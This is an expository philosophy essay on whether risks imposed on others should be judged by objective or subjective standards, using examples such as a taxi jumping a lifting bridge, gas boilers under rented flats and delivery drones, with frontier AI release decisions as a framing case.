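# Objective and Subjective Standards for Judging Technological Risks Imposed on Others

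## What a risk judgment is made of

The risks of technology are often imposed, meaning that one party's conduct creates a chance of harm for people who did not choose it. Cars kill pedestrians, and factories send fumes over neighbors who never buy their products. A self-regarding risk, by contrast, falls only on the person who chooses to run it. People disagree about how likely an accident is, how bad it would be and how much danger is acceptable. Each person can act on their own view of a self-regarding risk, but when a risk is imposed, one person's view determines what happens to someone else. May that person rely on their own beliefs, values and tolerance for danger, or must they meet a standard that does not depend on their opinion? Moral philosophers, decision theorists, judges and safety regulators have worked on versions of this question, which now arises for frontier AI, the most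 capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A simple example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), shows how much a risk judgment involves. A taxi is carrying a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives toward a canal bridge, which has begun to lift for a waiting ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger politely declines.

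The same jump can endanger different people. If the driver is alone in the car and nobody is below, the jump is foolish, but the driver alone bears the risk and stands to gain the five minutes. If three passengers hear the odds and agree to the jump, four people may die, but each has accepted the risk to themselves. If the driver accelerates without asking, the passengers still stand to gain five minutes, but at a risk they might have refused. If there is also a small boat under the bridge, a failed jump would drop the car on its crew. The crew are third parties, who neither provide the taxi nor ride in it. They gain nothing from the jump and do not know that anyone is considering it.

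The bridge, the speed and the 1% are the same in every case, so some other part of the judgment must make the difference between a stupid stunt and a serious wrong.

### Five parts

Anyone who decides about the jump has to settle five things, knowingly or not.

One part of a risk judgment is the probability of a crash. Another is the weighing of harms and benefits, which includes how much a life and five minutes saved are worth, and whether it matters that the driver is late for a shift or is taking a woman in labor to the hospital.

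Risk attitude, which is easier to overlook, is how much weight a person gives to worse outcomes compared with better ones, beyond their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates it from pessimism, which is a matter of belief. A pessimist overestimates the chance of the crash, while a cautious person may accept the stated 1% and still try to avoid the worst outcome, even if that means a worse average result. The encyclopedia's example is a ticket with a 50% chance of something worth 10 units to its holder and a 50% chance of nothing, which makes it worth 5 on average. A holder who would swap it for a guaranteed 3 is risk-averse but isn't mistaken about the odds.

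A risk judgment also needs a limit of acceptability, the level of danger above which a risk is unacceptable. Häggström would not object to a traffic maneuver with a fatal probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>, which is far below the danger of crossing a street. The limit lies somewhere between that probability and 1%, and someone has to specify it.

The last part of a risk judgment is the judge, the person or body whose answer to the other four questions counts. This could be the driver, the passengers, the bridge keeper or the body that sets the traffic code. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, likewise separates the question of who should evaluate a risk, and by which rules, from the question of when imposing it is acceptable.

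The division also helps with harder cases. Häggström wrote the taxi story to compare it with the decision OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faced in August 2025 about whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Häggström lists three differences: nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model, the stakes on both sides are vastly larger, and the taxi driver at least asked. These concern the probability, the weighing and the judge respectively, so settling one leaves the other two open.

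### What "objective" and "subjective" can mean

People who call for an "objective" view of the jump may want any of three things.

People who ask for an objective probability may want the mind-independent one, which holds whatever anyone believes. Suppose a driver is about to jump a bridge, and cars like the driver's crash in three of every hundred such jumps because of a hidden flaw in the tires. The mind-independent probability of a crash is then 3%, even if nobody has found the flaw. People may instead want the evidence-relative probability, the one the available evidence supports, which could be 1% while the flaw is undiscovered. The driver, overconfident from watching a lot of films, may have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of one in a million. Of these three probabilities, only the driver's credence is subjective.

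The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a matching distinction for wrongness (his definitions appear in *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine). An act can be wrong given all the relevant facts, given what the evidence supports, or given what the agent believes. Parfit thought we need all three senses because people who confuse them end up disagreeing for no reason. The driver's jump might be permissible given the driver's beliefs but wrong given the evidence.

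The remaining sense of "objective" is a common standard, meaning a rule of judgment that is the same for all agents and that someone could defend to the people exposed. For example, people choose a speed limit, but it binds even drivers who feel perfectly safe at twice the speed. This sense matters because the first two fit some parts of a risk judgment badly. An engineer can measure how often cars crash, but not the correct amount of caution or the chance of death at which a jump becomes unacceptable. For those parts, "objective" usually has to mean a common standard.

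"Subjective" is also ambiguous, as is the claim that risk is "in the eye of the beholder," because neither specifies whose view is meant. The driver's opinion of the jump is subjective, and so is the opinion of the boat crew under the bridge.

| Part | An objective answer | A subjective answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How often such jumps fail, or what the evidence supports | What the driver believes, or what the crew believe |
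| Weighing | One scale for lives and minutes, the same in every taxi | What the lives and minutes are worth to the driver, or to those who could die |
| Risk attitude | A degree of caution required of every driver | The driver's own nerve, or the crew's |
| Limit | A published maximum chance of death | The most that the driver, or a crew member, would put up with |
| Judge | An official who applies public rules | The driver, or each person in danger |

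A person can consistently apply an objective standard to one part of a risk judgment and a subjective standard to another. A passenger who insists on real crash statistics but thinks riders should decide for themselves how much five minutes is worth is an objectivist about probability and a subjectivist about weighing. People also mix standards in the AI debate. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. This is a personal limit for a risk to everyone, and it doesn't specify how to estimate the probability being compared with it. For that estimate, Häggström wants a much less personal standard, which would require developers to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

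### The sum, and what goes into it

The usual way to combine probability and weighing is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose that each person in the taxi has 40 years left to live, about 21 million minutes, and that minutes of life are all that counts. For each of them the jump is then worth

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 21,000,000 ≈ −210,000 minutes,

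an average loss of about 146 days, against zero for waiting. The jump would break even only if the chance of a crash were around one in four million.

In standard decision theory, the numbers in the formula come from the agent, though the formula itself doesn't require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality, on which a person is rational if their beliefs and desires fit together, whether or not the beliefs are reasonable or the desires appropriate. A driver who is sure of making the jump and loves the thrill can count as rational on this account.

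Professional risk analysts fill in the same formula differently. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that all the major variants of technological risk analysis rest on one model, "objectivist expected utility". In this model, probabilities are frequencies or physical tendencies, not merely degrees of belief, and utilities are based on a countable quantity, most often deaths. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives a typical calculation. If an operation has a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, its risk is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. Analysts have treated nuclear meltdowns the same way. Hansson quotes one who estimated that the worst accident normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup> per reactor-year, which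 comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year.

Hansson grants that the model works well for frequent, similar accidents. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, choosing the lower expected number is a fairly safe way to get fewer actual deaths, because random variation largely evens out over so many accidents. This argument for the model doesn't apply to a unique or very rare event, where random variation doesn't even out.

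Hansson mainly objects to how risk is labelled. Researchers who study "risk perception" commonly call the calculated figure the "objective risk" and whatever the public reports the "subjective risk". Textbooks teach a similar contrast. Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty*, a summary for engineering students, defines objective risk by how likely the event actually is, and subjective or "perceived" risk by what a person believes about the world. If those are the only two categories, anyone who departs from the calculated figure appears to have made a factual error.

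But the figure already contains value judgments. Somebody chose to count deaths, and a different measure of harm would give a different figure. Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability is also a choice. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths both come to one expected death, yet Hansson points out that there are moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other. A person who fears the large accident more may accept every probability in the analysis and reject only the multiplication. Adding up harms without asking whose they are is another value judgment. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 whether a failed jump would kill only the driver or the driver would swim clear and a lone boatman would die. Hansson is willing to say that the *size* of the risk is equal in two such cases, but it does not follow that the two risks are equally acceptable.

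This criticism counts strongly against the way analysts use the word "objective", but only weakly against objectivity in general. It does not make the chance of a crash a matter of taste. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of them. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, defends objectivity more strongly, accepting that descriptions of risk involve value judgments and emotions but arguing that they can still be objective if the word no longer has to mean "value-free". Both positions leave room for a common standard with openly stated values.

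### When the risk is only one's own

For a driver alone in the car, the default is that a competent adult decides whether to take the risk. John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagines an officer who sees someone start across a bridge that is certain to give way, with no time to warn him. The officer may seize the walker and turn him back, since the walker does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous and the walker might well get across, Mill thinks the officer should warn him and then let him choose, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough.

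Mill's default is less subjectivist than it sounds. The walker decides how to weigh the risk, how much caution to exercise and where to stop, but the condition of the bridge doesn't depend on his judgment, and the warning is meant to make his beliefs about it accurate. Mill defends warning labels on poisons for the same reason, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. The default is therefore limited when people lack information, and also when they are children, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

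If the walker hears the warning and does not believe it, Mill would let him go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a "weak" paternalist who would stop him, at least sometimes. On this view, others may correct a person's mistakes about facts but not their values. They may restrain someone who jumps from a window expecting to float gently down, but not someone who jumps because they think spontaneity is important.

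Seat-belt laws are harder to reconcile with the default, because they bind adults who know the figures. A weak paternalist can defend them for people who prefer safety to convenience but still fail to buckle up. Another defense is that we would agree to such a law in advance, knowing how readily we trade a future benefit for a present one. Neither defense easily justifies binding informed adults who prefer to ride unbelted, but legislators have mostly overruled that preference. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), New Hampshire is the only US state that does not require adults to wear belts in the front seat, and one of 16 that do not require them to do so in the back. The institute estimates that a full belt law that let police stop drivers for that offense alone would cut deaths among New Hampshire's vehicle occupants aged 13 and over by 8.9%.

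## Why imposing a risk needs more justification than taking one

A seat-belt law needs a special defense that a drunk-driving law doesn't, because adults who don't wear seat belts mostly endanger themselves. Most people accept this asymmetry without argument. A person may take a 1% chance of death alone, however foolishly, but may not impose the same chance on a boat crew who never agreed to it. Philosophers disagree about why, and their explanations differ greatly in how much say they give that person over the crew's danger.

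McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from what people believe about imposed risks. Some risks are permissible only if the person exposed consents. An imposer whose risk leads to an injury may owe compensation. The potential victim or a bystander may sometimes use force to stop the imposer, and the state may punish people for imposing certain risks. Little of this applies to a driver who endangers only himself, since he cannot owe himself compensation. Rights mostly concern consent, compensation, self-defense and punishment, so it is natural to suppose that people have a right against risk itself.

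### A right against risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why a society should prohibit people from injuring each other instead of letting them do it and pay full compensation. Part of his answer was that such a system would leave fear uncompensated. If anyone may break an arm for a price, everybody has to live with the prospect, but only those whose arms are broken get paid. For risky activities, Nozick proposed a compromise. People may forbid someone from doing something that is unusually dangerous in that person's hands, but if the activity is a common and important part of life, they must compensate the person for the disadvantage. For example, if people with epilepsy are barred from driving, the neighbors who gain safety owe them something in return, such as the cost of taxis. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing, because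 that activity isn't a common and important part of life.

Nozick admitted that risk poses serious problems for a theory of rights, because almost everything people do endangers somebody. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. If everyone has a right against every risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may make toast or drive a car. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

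The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered and rejected the obvious fix of limiting the right to high risks, and the counterexamples to it are strong. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Someone picks a six-chambered revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so the right would not apply, yet a bystander could surely use force to stop it. McCarthy gives a different case, in which a man wants to dump a noxious chemical. Using a pond gives one neighbor a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, while using a river gives a million people a 1 in a million chance each. If the threshold falls between these two risks, only using the pond infringes anyone's rights, even though using the river causes one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond.

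McCarthy therefore keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose someone needs a little of a drug to survive, and the owner of a large supply is away on vacation. Taking it is permissible, but the taker then owes the owner compensation, which suggests the owner had a right all along. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. For a risk, the burden is the expected harm, so a little good is enough to justify a tiny risk. Speeding requires a reason such as a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent.

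This avoids paralysis, but Smith finds it jarring that a right could give way to a wish for toast. The complaint has some force, since a right that any benefit can outweigh looks like just another burden to weigh against benefits. The word "sufficiently" makes the right stronger than that. McCarthy thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden, and that the imposer must also ask first where that is practical. Nobody expects people who endanger only themselves to meet these conditions.

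A harder problem is that weighing risks against benefits can give the same result for acts that differ morally. McCarthy compares a Sunday drive that puts a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road, with a game of Russian roulette played on Jones using a gun with a million chambers. The risks are equal, and we can suppose the pleasure is too. McCarthy explains the moral difference by saying that the player intends the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a person with a broken toaster who plays the low-risk game on a neighbor in exchange for a piece of toast. This person wants only the toast, yet the act is hardly better. Smith would distinguish a risk's probability from its normalcy, which is roughly how abnormal events would have to be for the harm to occur. Something has to malfunction for a toaster to catch fire, but not for a randomly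 chosen gun to contain a bullet.

It is also unclear what a right against risk protects when nobody gets hurt. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose that a toxin in workplace air gives 25% of men a severe lung disease. Each man either has the traits that let the toxin affect him or lacks them, so the 25% describes only the group and the limits of what anyone knows about its members. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people, because they have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in the lives themselves. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, report that the philosopher John Oberdiek likens a risk to a death trap laid in someone's way. Even a person who never steps in it has fewer safe paths to choose from. This comparison fits the asymmetry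 between imposing a risk and taking one well, because a person who takes a risk alone gives up only their own safe paths.

### Practices that benefit the people exposed

Hansson also begins with a general right not to be exposed to risk, but he holds that a large benefit alone is not enough to override it. He calls the search for legitimate exceptions the exemption problem. On his criterion, as Maheshwari and Nyholm state it, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger each other but all get to drive in exchange, and people who don't drive still get food and ambulances by road. The jump over the canal fails because boat crews gain nothing from a practice of jumping open bridges.

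Steigleder reaches a similar compromise by pairing a right not to be exposed to relevant harms without sufficient reason with a limited right to do things that put others at risk. The second right matters because a ban on all risk would harm the people it protects by preventing them from doing most of what they want to do.

Hansson's criterion protects the boat crew more than McCarthy's does, because a benefit to somebody else, however large, doesn't justify the danger to them. But how much it protects people depends heavily on how widely the "system" is defined. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path, never flies, and loses an arm to a piece of falling debris. Jeb only stands to lose if the system is air travel, but he may gain more than he loses if it is the whole modern economy, though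 an Amish farmer presumably gains less than most people. An airline would prefer the wider definition, as would any company defending a new hazard. The criterion therefore protects people only if somebody other than the imposer decides what the system includes.

### Why informed consent does not scale

Actual consent would settle the matter more simply, because passengers who agree to the jump have chosen the risk themselves. Medicine works roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the consent requirement lets a single patient, who is not an expert, veto some interventions even against the will of many expert physicians.

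An individual veto is workable in medicine because a refusal stops only that patient's treatment. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between the two fields. A chemical plant can't limit its risks to the neighbors who have consented. If it would expose 10,000 people, each with an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

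According to Häggström, Hansson (2006) argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that requiring informed consent amounts to a ban on projects that affect many people if every affected person has a veto. Without a veto, the procedure may be worthwhile, but it isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that a universal veto would halt the kind of technological progress that has created so much wealth.

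McCarthy tries to keep some role for consent by arguing that people who impose a risk ought to seek it, though not necessarily obtain it, unless seeking it would be unduly onerous. It often is, because the people who will bear the risk can't be identified or are too numerous to ask. This seems right for a Sunday drive but is less comfortable for a large project, because the excuse for not asking gets stronger as more people are endangered.

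Häggström would replace individual consent with collective consent. For advanced AI, he thinks this would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and a well-informed electorate, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Such a vote would make a decision much more legitimate than a chief executive's opinion could. But the vote would still bind the people who lost, so they would need some further reason to accept the danger.

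### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism tries to supply that reason. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, and nobody may add several people's objections together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) recounts Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. No number of annoyed viewers could justify leaving Jones there, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

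Risk makes it unclear what a person's complaint is. Suppose a company wants to fly delivery drones over a region of a million people. Each resident would have a 1 in 10,000 lifetime chance of being killed by a falling drone, so about 100 of them would die. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody would die is around 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. The drones would also save each resident ten minutes a week for 40 years, or 20,800 minutes in total.

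An ex ante contractualist judges the plan by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. If minutes of life are again all that counts, and each resident has 40 years (21 million minutes) left, the risk shortens each resident's life by 2,100 minutes on average and the drones save ten times that, so nobody has a good reason to object. An ex post contractualist judges the plan by how people will end up. About 100 people will lose 40 years each, while a ban would at worst make someone spend two weeks on errands. Any one of those 100 could therefore reject the plan, even though we can't yet name them.

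Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), describes this as a dilemma. Ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, but purely ex ante objections may leave contractualism with nothing to recommend except ordinary cost-benefit analysis, to which Scanlon wanted an alternative.

James and Johann Frick both favor the ex ante side. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main argument, which concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to Ann and the risky one 0.999 × 10 =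 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one, and the same is true of every other child. The ex post test favors the safe vaccine, against the interests of all million children at the time of the choice.

Rüger calls this argument seductive but rejects it, using a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, all but one of them bulletproof. The villain will either shoot the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will be disfigured by flying glass and left with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists must save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so the expected value for each is about 9.62 with the single shot and 9.52 with the 25 shots. The ex ante test then favors killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger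 can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we owe that person.

Steuwer tries to save the ex ante view by changing which probabilities it uses. Suppose a dust cloud over California will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a particular genetic predisposition. Each Californian appears to face a risk of 1 in 40 million, but the person with the predisposition faces certain death, and Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full. If a truly random process picked the victim instead, nobody would be doomed in advance and everyone's complaint would be tiny. Frick, by contrast, uses probabilities that reflect what we know. He would even allow a vaccine that is certain to fail some children if the test to identify them were too expensive. On his version, an imposer's ignorance can make a risk easier to justify, so an imposer who stands to gain has a reason not to investigate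 closely.

The ex ante test also has trouble once the harm has happened. Endörfer supposes that ten million people like Jeb live under flight paths without benefiting from them, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury. If fair compensation for an arm were $1 million, the discounted burden on each person would be $1. Paying everyone a dollar in advance would answer every complaint, but Jeb would get nothing more after losing his arm, which Endörfer considers callous. An ex ante contractualist could answer that people would rather have insurance than the dollar, but then Jeb's claim would depend on how cautious his neighbors are.

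The ex post view easily explains why Jeb deserves full compensation, but it would ground the planes unless compensation can reduce the victims' complaints enough. Endörfer also limits the view to foreseeable harm, but Steuwer shows that a line between certain and uncertain harm can be fragile, since adding a freak possibility that everyone survives makes a certain death uncertain without changing anything of moral importance. On balance, the ex ante test seems better for deciding whether an activity that benefits everyone may go ahead, and the ex post test for deciding what its victims can claim afterwards.

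### Risk as domination

None of these tests covers how the imposer got the power to impose the risk. In December 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tires. One of the cars had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family "wanted to be part of their beta test".

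Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had a complaint even though the car missed. They borrow the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, whether or not it is used. The standard example is an enslaved person whose master is kind and never interferes, but who is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Such power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that no law required anyone to consult the people living there.

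A person who catches a virus through carelessness had control over the exposure. The janitors who cleaned Amazon's San Francisco offices in March 2020 lacked that control because their contractors did not tell them that infected people had used the rooms they were sent into. The probability of infection might be the same in both cases. A low probability is a weaker defense for imposing a risk on this account than on the others, because the complaint is about depending on someone else's will.

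Taken literally, though, the account also implies that a game of frisbee in the park is wrong, because it exposes passers-by to a small risk at the players' discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such domination counts against the game but that other considerations often outweigh it. This reply is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be wrong whatever its benefits. It also means that the account needs another theory to weigh domination against other considerations. Ending domination is also not enough to make a risk acceptable, since a town council could consult everyone, answer to the voters and still approve something far too dangerous. The account is most useful for deciding who should judge a risk, and offers little help in deciding where the limit should be.

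### The consequentialist explanation

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can deny that a harm, even death, is worse in itself when the risk was imposed rather than chosen. The two cases still differ in how well people choose, and three ordinary facts explain most of why imposing a risk needs more justification than taking one.

The driver knows how much five minutes matter to him today but knows nothing about the boatman, who may have four children. The driver also has the wrong incentives. If only the boatman would die in a failed jump, the boatman bears the whole expected loss of about 210,000 minutes, while a driver who doesn't care about the car expects to gain almost five minutes. People also value choosing for themselves, so the same chance of death is a greater loss to someone who had no say in it. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote the philosopher Andreas Teuber, who grants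 that we may misjudge the dangers we control but adds that "we also value that control".

This explanation needs no special right, and it allows ordinary life to continue, since people don't have to justify small risks, such as the fire risk from making toast, to each neighbor. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, also gives a strong argument against its rivals. She points out that in practice no conduct is certain to harm others when judged in advance, so a theory limited to certain harms covers almost nothing. Once contractualists turn to risk, Fried argues, they either add up burdens and benefits under another name or forbid most of ordinary life.

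The drone example shows that the first half of this charge is not always fair. The ex ante test and the consequentialist sum give the same result when the million residents get the deliveries themselves, but their results can differ when the residents get nothing and the drones only fly over them to reach ten million customers elsewhere.

| Who benefits from the drones | Consequentialist sum | Ex ante test | Hansson's criterion | Ex post test, without compensation |
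|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million residents, 20,800 minutes each | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Ten million customers elsewhere, 20,800 minutes each | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ten million customers elsewhere, 1,000 minutes each | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In the last row, the customers save 10 billion minutes in total and the residents' expected loss is 2.1 billion, so the drones produce an expected net gain. But each resident loses 2,100 minutes on average so that each customer can gain 1,000, and a contractualist may not add the customers' gains together.

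The consequentialist explanation is also weaker when its three facts don't hold. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person who will never find out, and the player is well informed and will pay for any damage. Most people still think the sleeper has a complaint. A consequentialist can reply that we need rules for ordinary people, who tend to judge their own gambles too favorably, and that making an exception for such cases would do more harm than good. That is a sound reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why the sleeper in particular seems to be wronged.

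### When the imposer's own judgment may decide

Someone who imposes a risk, like the driver at the canal, may be the only person in a position to make the decision. Most of these accounts allow this at least sometimes, but none of them allows, without conditions, that the person's own beliefs and values make the decision right.

Where consent is possible, the people exposed weigh the risk themselves. The driver must tell them the truth about the odds, and the decision depends on their willingness to take the risk rather than his. Where Nozick would permit an act with compensation, the driver may decide whether the jump is worth the compensation, but the victim's loss determines how much he owes. McCarthy's drug-taker has to decide alone because the owner is away, but taking the drug is permissible only because a life is at stake. Wanting it very badly would not be enough. Hansson's criterion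 likewise depends on whether the system really works to the exposed person's advantage, and the person imposing the risk can be wrong about that.

Contractualists go furthest toward a common standard. As Endörfer explains, Scanlon's test uses the reasons people in a given position normally have, not the preferences of the actual individuals. A driver can't appeal to a personal love of speed, and a resident can't veto drones solely because of an unusual terror of them.

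Consequentialists are the most willing to trust an imposer, provided that the imposer knows enough and bears the costs. Whether a particular company meets those conditions is a factual question that the company is badly placed to answer about itself. On the domination account, even if a company estimated the danger accurately, weighed it fairly and stayed under any sensible limit, the people under its drones would still have a complaint if nobody could have stopped it from doing otherwise.

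## Which probability counts when the risk falls on someone else

Nearly every account of imposed risk uses a probability. McCarthy needs one to measure the burden on a right-holder, and ex ante contractualists need one to discount a complaint. But the imposer's credence, the evidence-relative probability and the mind-independent chance can differ greatly, and an imposer who is free to choose among them can make many risks look small.

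Suppose three landlords each have an old gas boiler beneath a flat where a family lives. The families did not choose the boilers and do not use them. All three boilers have the same crack, which the landlords do not know about, and boilers with this crack kill someone upstairs in 1 of every 50 winters. Suppose also that nobody may run a boiler with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per winter of killing a neighbor.

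The careless landlord has seen soot around the burner and heard the family complain of headaches, but sincerely believes that the boiler is fine. Half of all old boilers with these signs have the crack, so the chance of a death on this evidence is 1 in 100. The careful landlord paid for an inspection, and the inspector missed the crack. One in 1,000 boilers of this age has the crack and inspectors miss 1 crack in 100, so the chance of a death after a clean report is about 1 in 5 million. The evasive landlord has seen no warning signs, so the chance of a death is 1 in 50,000. This landlord turned down a free inspection because a new boiler would be expensive.

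| Probability used | Careless landlord | Careful landlord | Evasive landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-independent chance | 1 in 50: wrong | 1 in 50: wrong | 1 in 50: wrong |
| Landlord's credence | Almost 0: permissible | 1 in 5 million: permissible | 1 in 50,000: permissible |
| Evidence in hand | 1 in 100: wrong | 1 in 5 million: permissible | 1 in 50,000: permissible |
| Evidence after a reasonable inquiry | About 1 in 50: wrong | 1 in 5 million: permissible | About 1 in 50: wrong |

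If credences set the standard, all three may run their boilers, and the careless landlord has the best defense because he is the most confident. The philosopher John Oberdiek rejects this standard in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017). According to the legal scholar Kenneth Simons's 2018 review for Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks a purely subjective account can't explain why we fault people who ignore evidence of danger.

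The mind-independent chance has the opposite defect: it makes the careful landlord's conduct as wrong as the careless one's. A defender can consistently say that the careful landlord acted wrongly but isn't to blame, but that gives the landlord no advice that anyone could have followed in the autumn. Simons notes that a rule of strict responsibility can require people to pay for harm even if they should not have acted differently, so the careful landlord might still owe the family compensation for any harm from the crack without having done anything wrong.

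Only the last row matches what most people would say about all three. It also needs the most explanation, because somebody has to decide what counts as a reasonable inquiry.

### The doctor's three drugs

The standard case against judging conduct by the facts comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

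Suppose that a full cure is worth 10 to the patient, partial relief 9 and death −1,000, and that drug A is certain to bring partial relief. Then A has an expected value of 9, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495. Jill should obviously prescribe A. Yet she knows that A is the wrong choice given all the facts, because either B or C would cure the patient. A doctor who tried to avoid acting wrongly in this sense would have to prescribe B or C and accept a 50% chance of killing the patient.

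One response is that there are two kinds of rightness, which correspond to Parfit's fact-based and evidence-based senses of "wrong". In the terms of Burri's *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (2022), B is objectively permissible because the facts allow it, and A is subjectively permissible because the evidence does. Subjective permissibility in Burri's sense requires evidence, not just a sincere opinion. The philosopher W. D. Ross, like Parfit later, thought such a distinction would reconcile people who seemed to disagree about an act.

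In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman argues that Ross was mistaken. Jill can write only one prescription, and it doesn't help her to hear that one drug is right in one sense and a different drug is right in another. Zimmerman notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson also recognized only one "advice" sense of "ought". But Thomson tied that sense to the actual facts, and advice seems at first to support Thomson's view. A colleague who knew that B was the cure would tell Jill to prescribe B, whatever Jill's evidence supported.

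This is only a weak argument for judging by the facts, because the colleague's advice is new evidence. The evidence-relative answer is A until Jill gets that advice, and then it becomes B, the same answer the facts give. The facts still help to show what more evidence would be worth. Finding out which drug cures would raise the value of Jill's best option from 9 to 10, so she should investigate only if the burden on the patient is smaller than the difference in value between relief and a cure.

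### Why "the objective risk" may have no single value

In the landlord example, it is a given that cracked boilers kill in 1 of every 50 winters. Burri observes that moral philosophers habitually stipulate risks this way, as if the size of a risk posed no problem. Outside such examples, somebody has to get the figure from a record of similar cases, and people can disagree about which cases are similar.

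Burri imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 of these walks end in a serious accident, or one per million hours. Suppose that pit bulls account for 3.65 million of those hours and 73 of the accidents, or 20 per million hours. Suppose too that experienced owners with leashed dogs account for 100 million hours and 10 accidents, or 0.1 per million. Faustus is a good-natured pit bull whose owner is experienced and uses a leash. An hour's walk with Faustus therefore has a risk of 20 in a million as a pit bull walk and 0.1 in a million as a leashed walk with an experienced owner. A limit of 5 in a million would forbid the walk if applied to the first figure and permit it if applied to the second.

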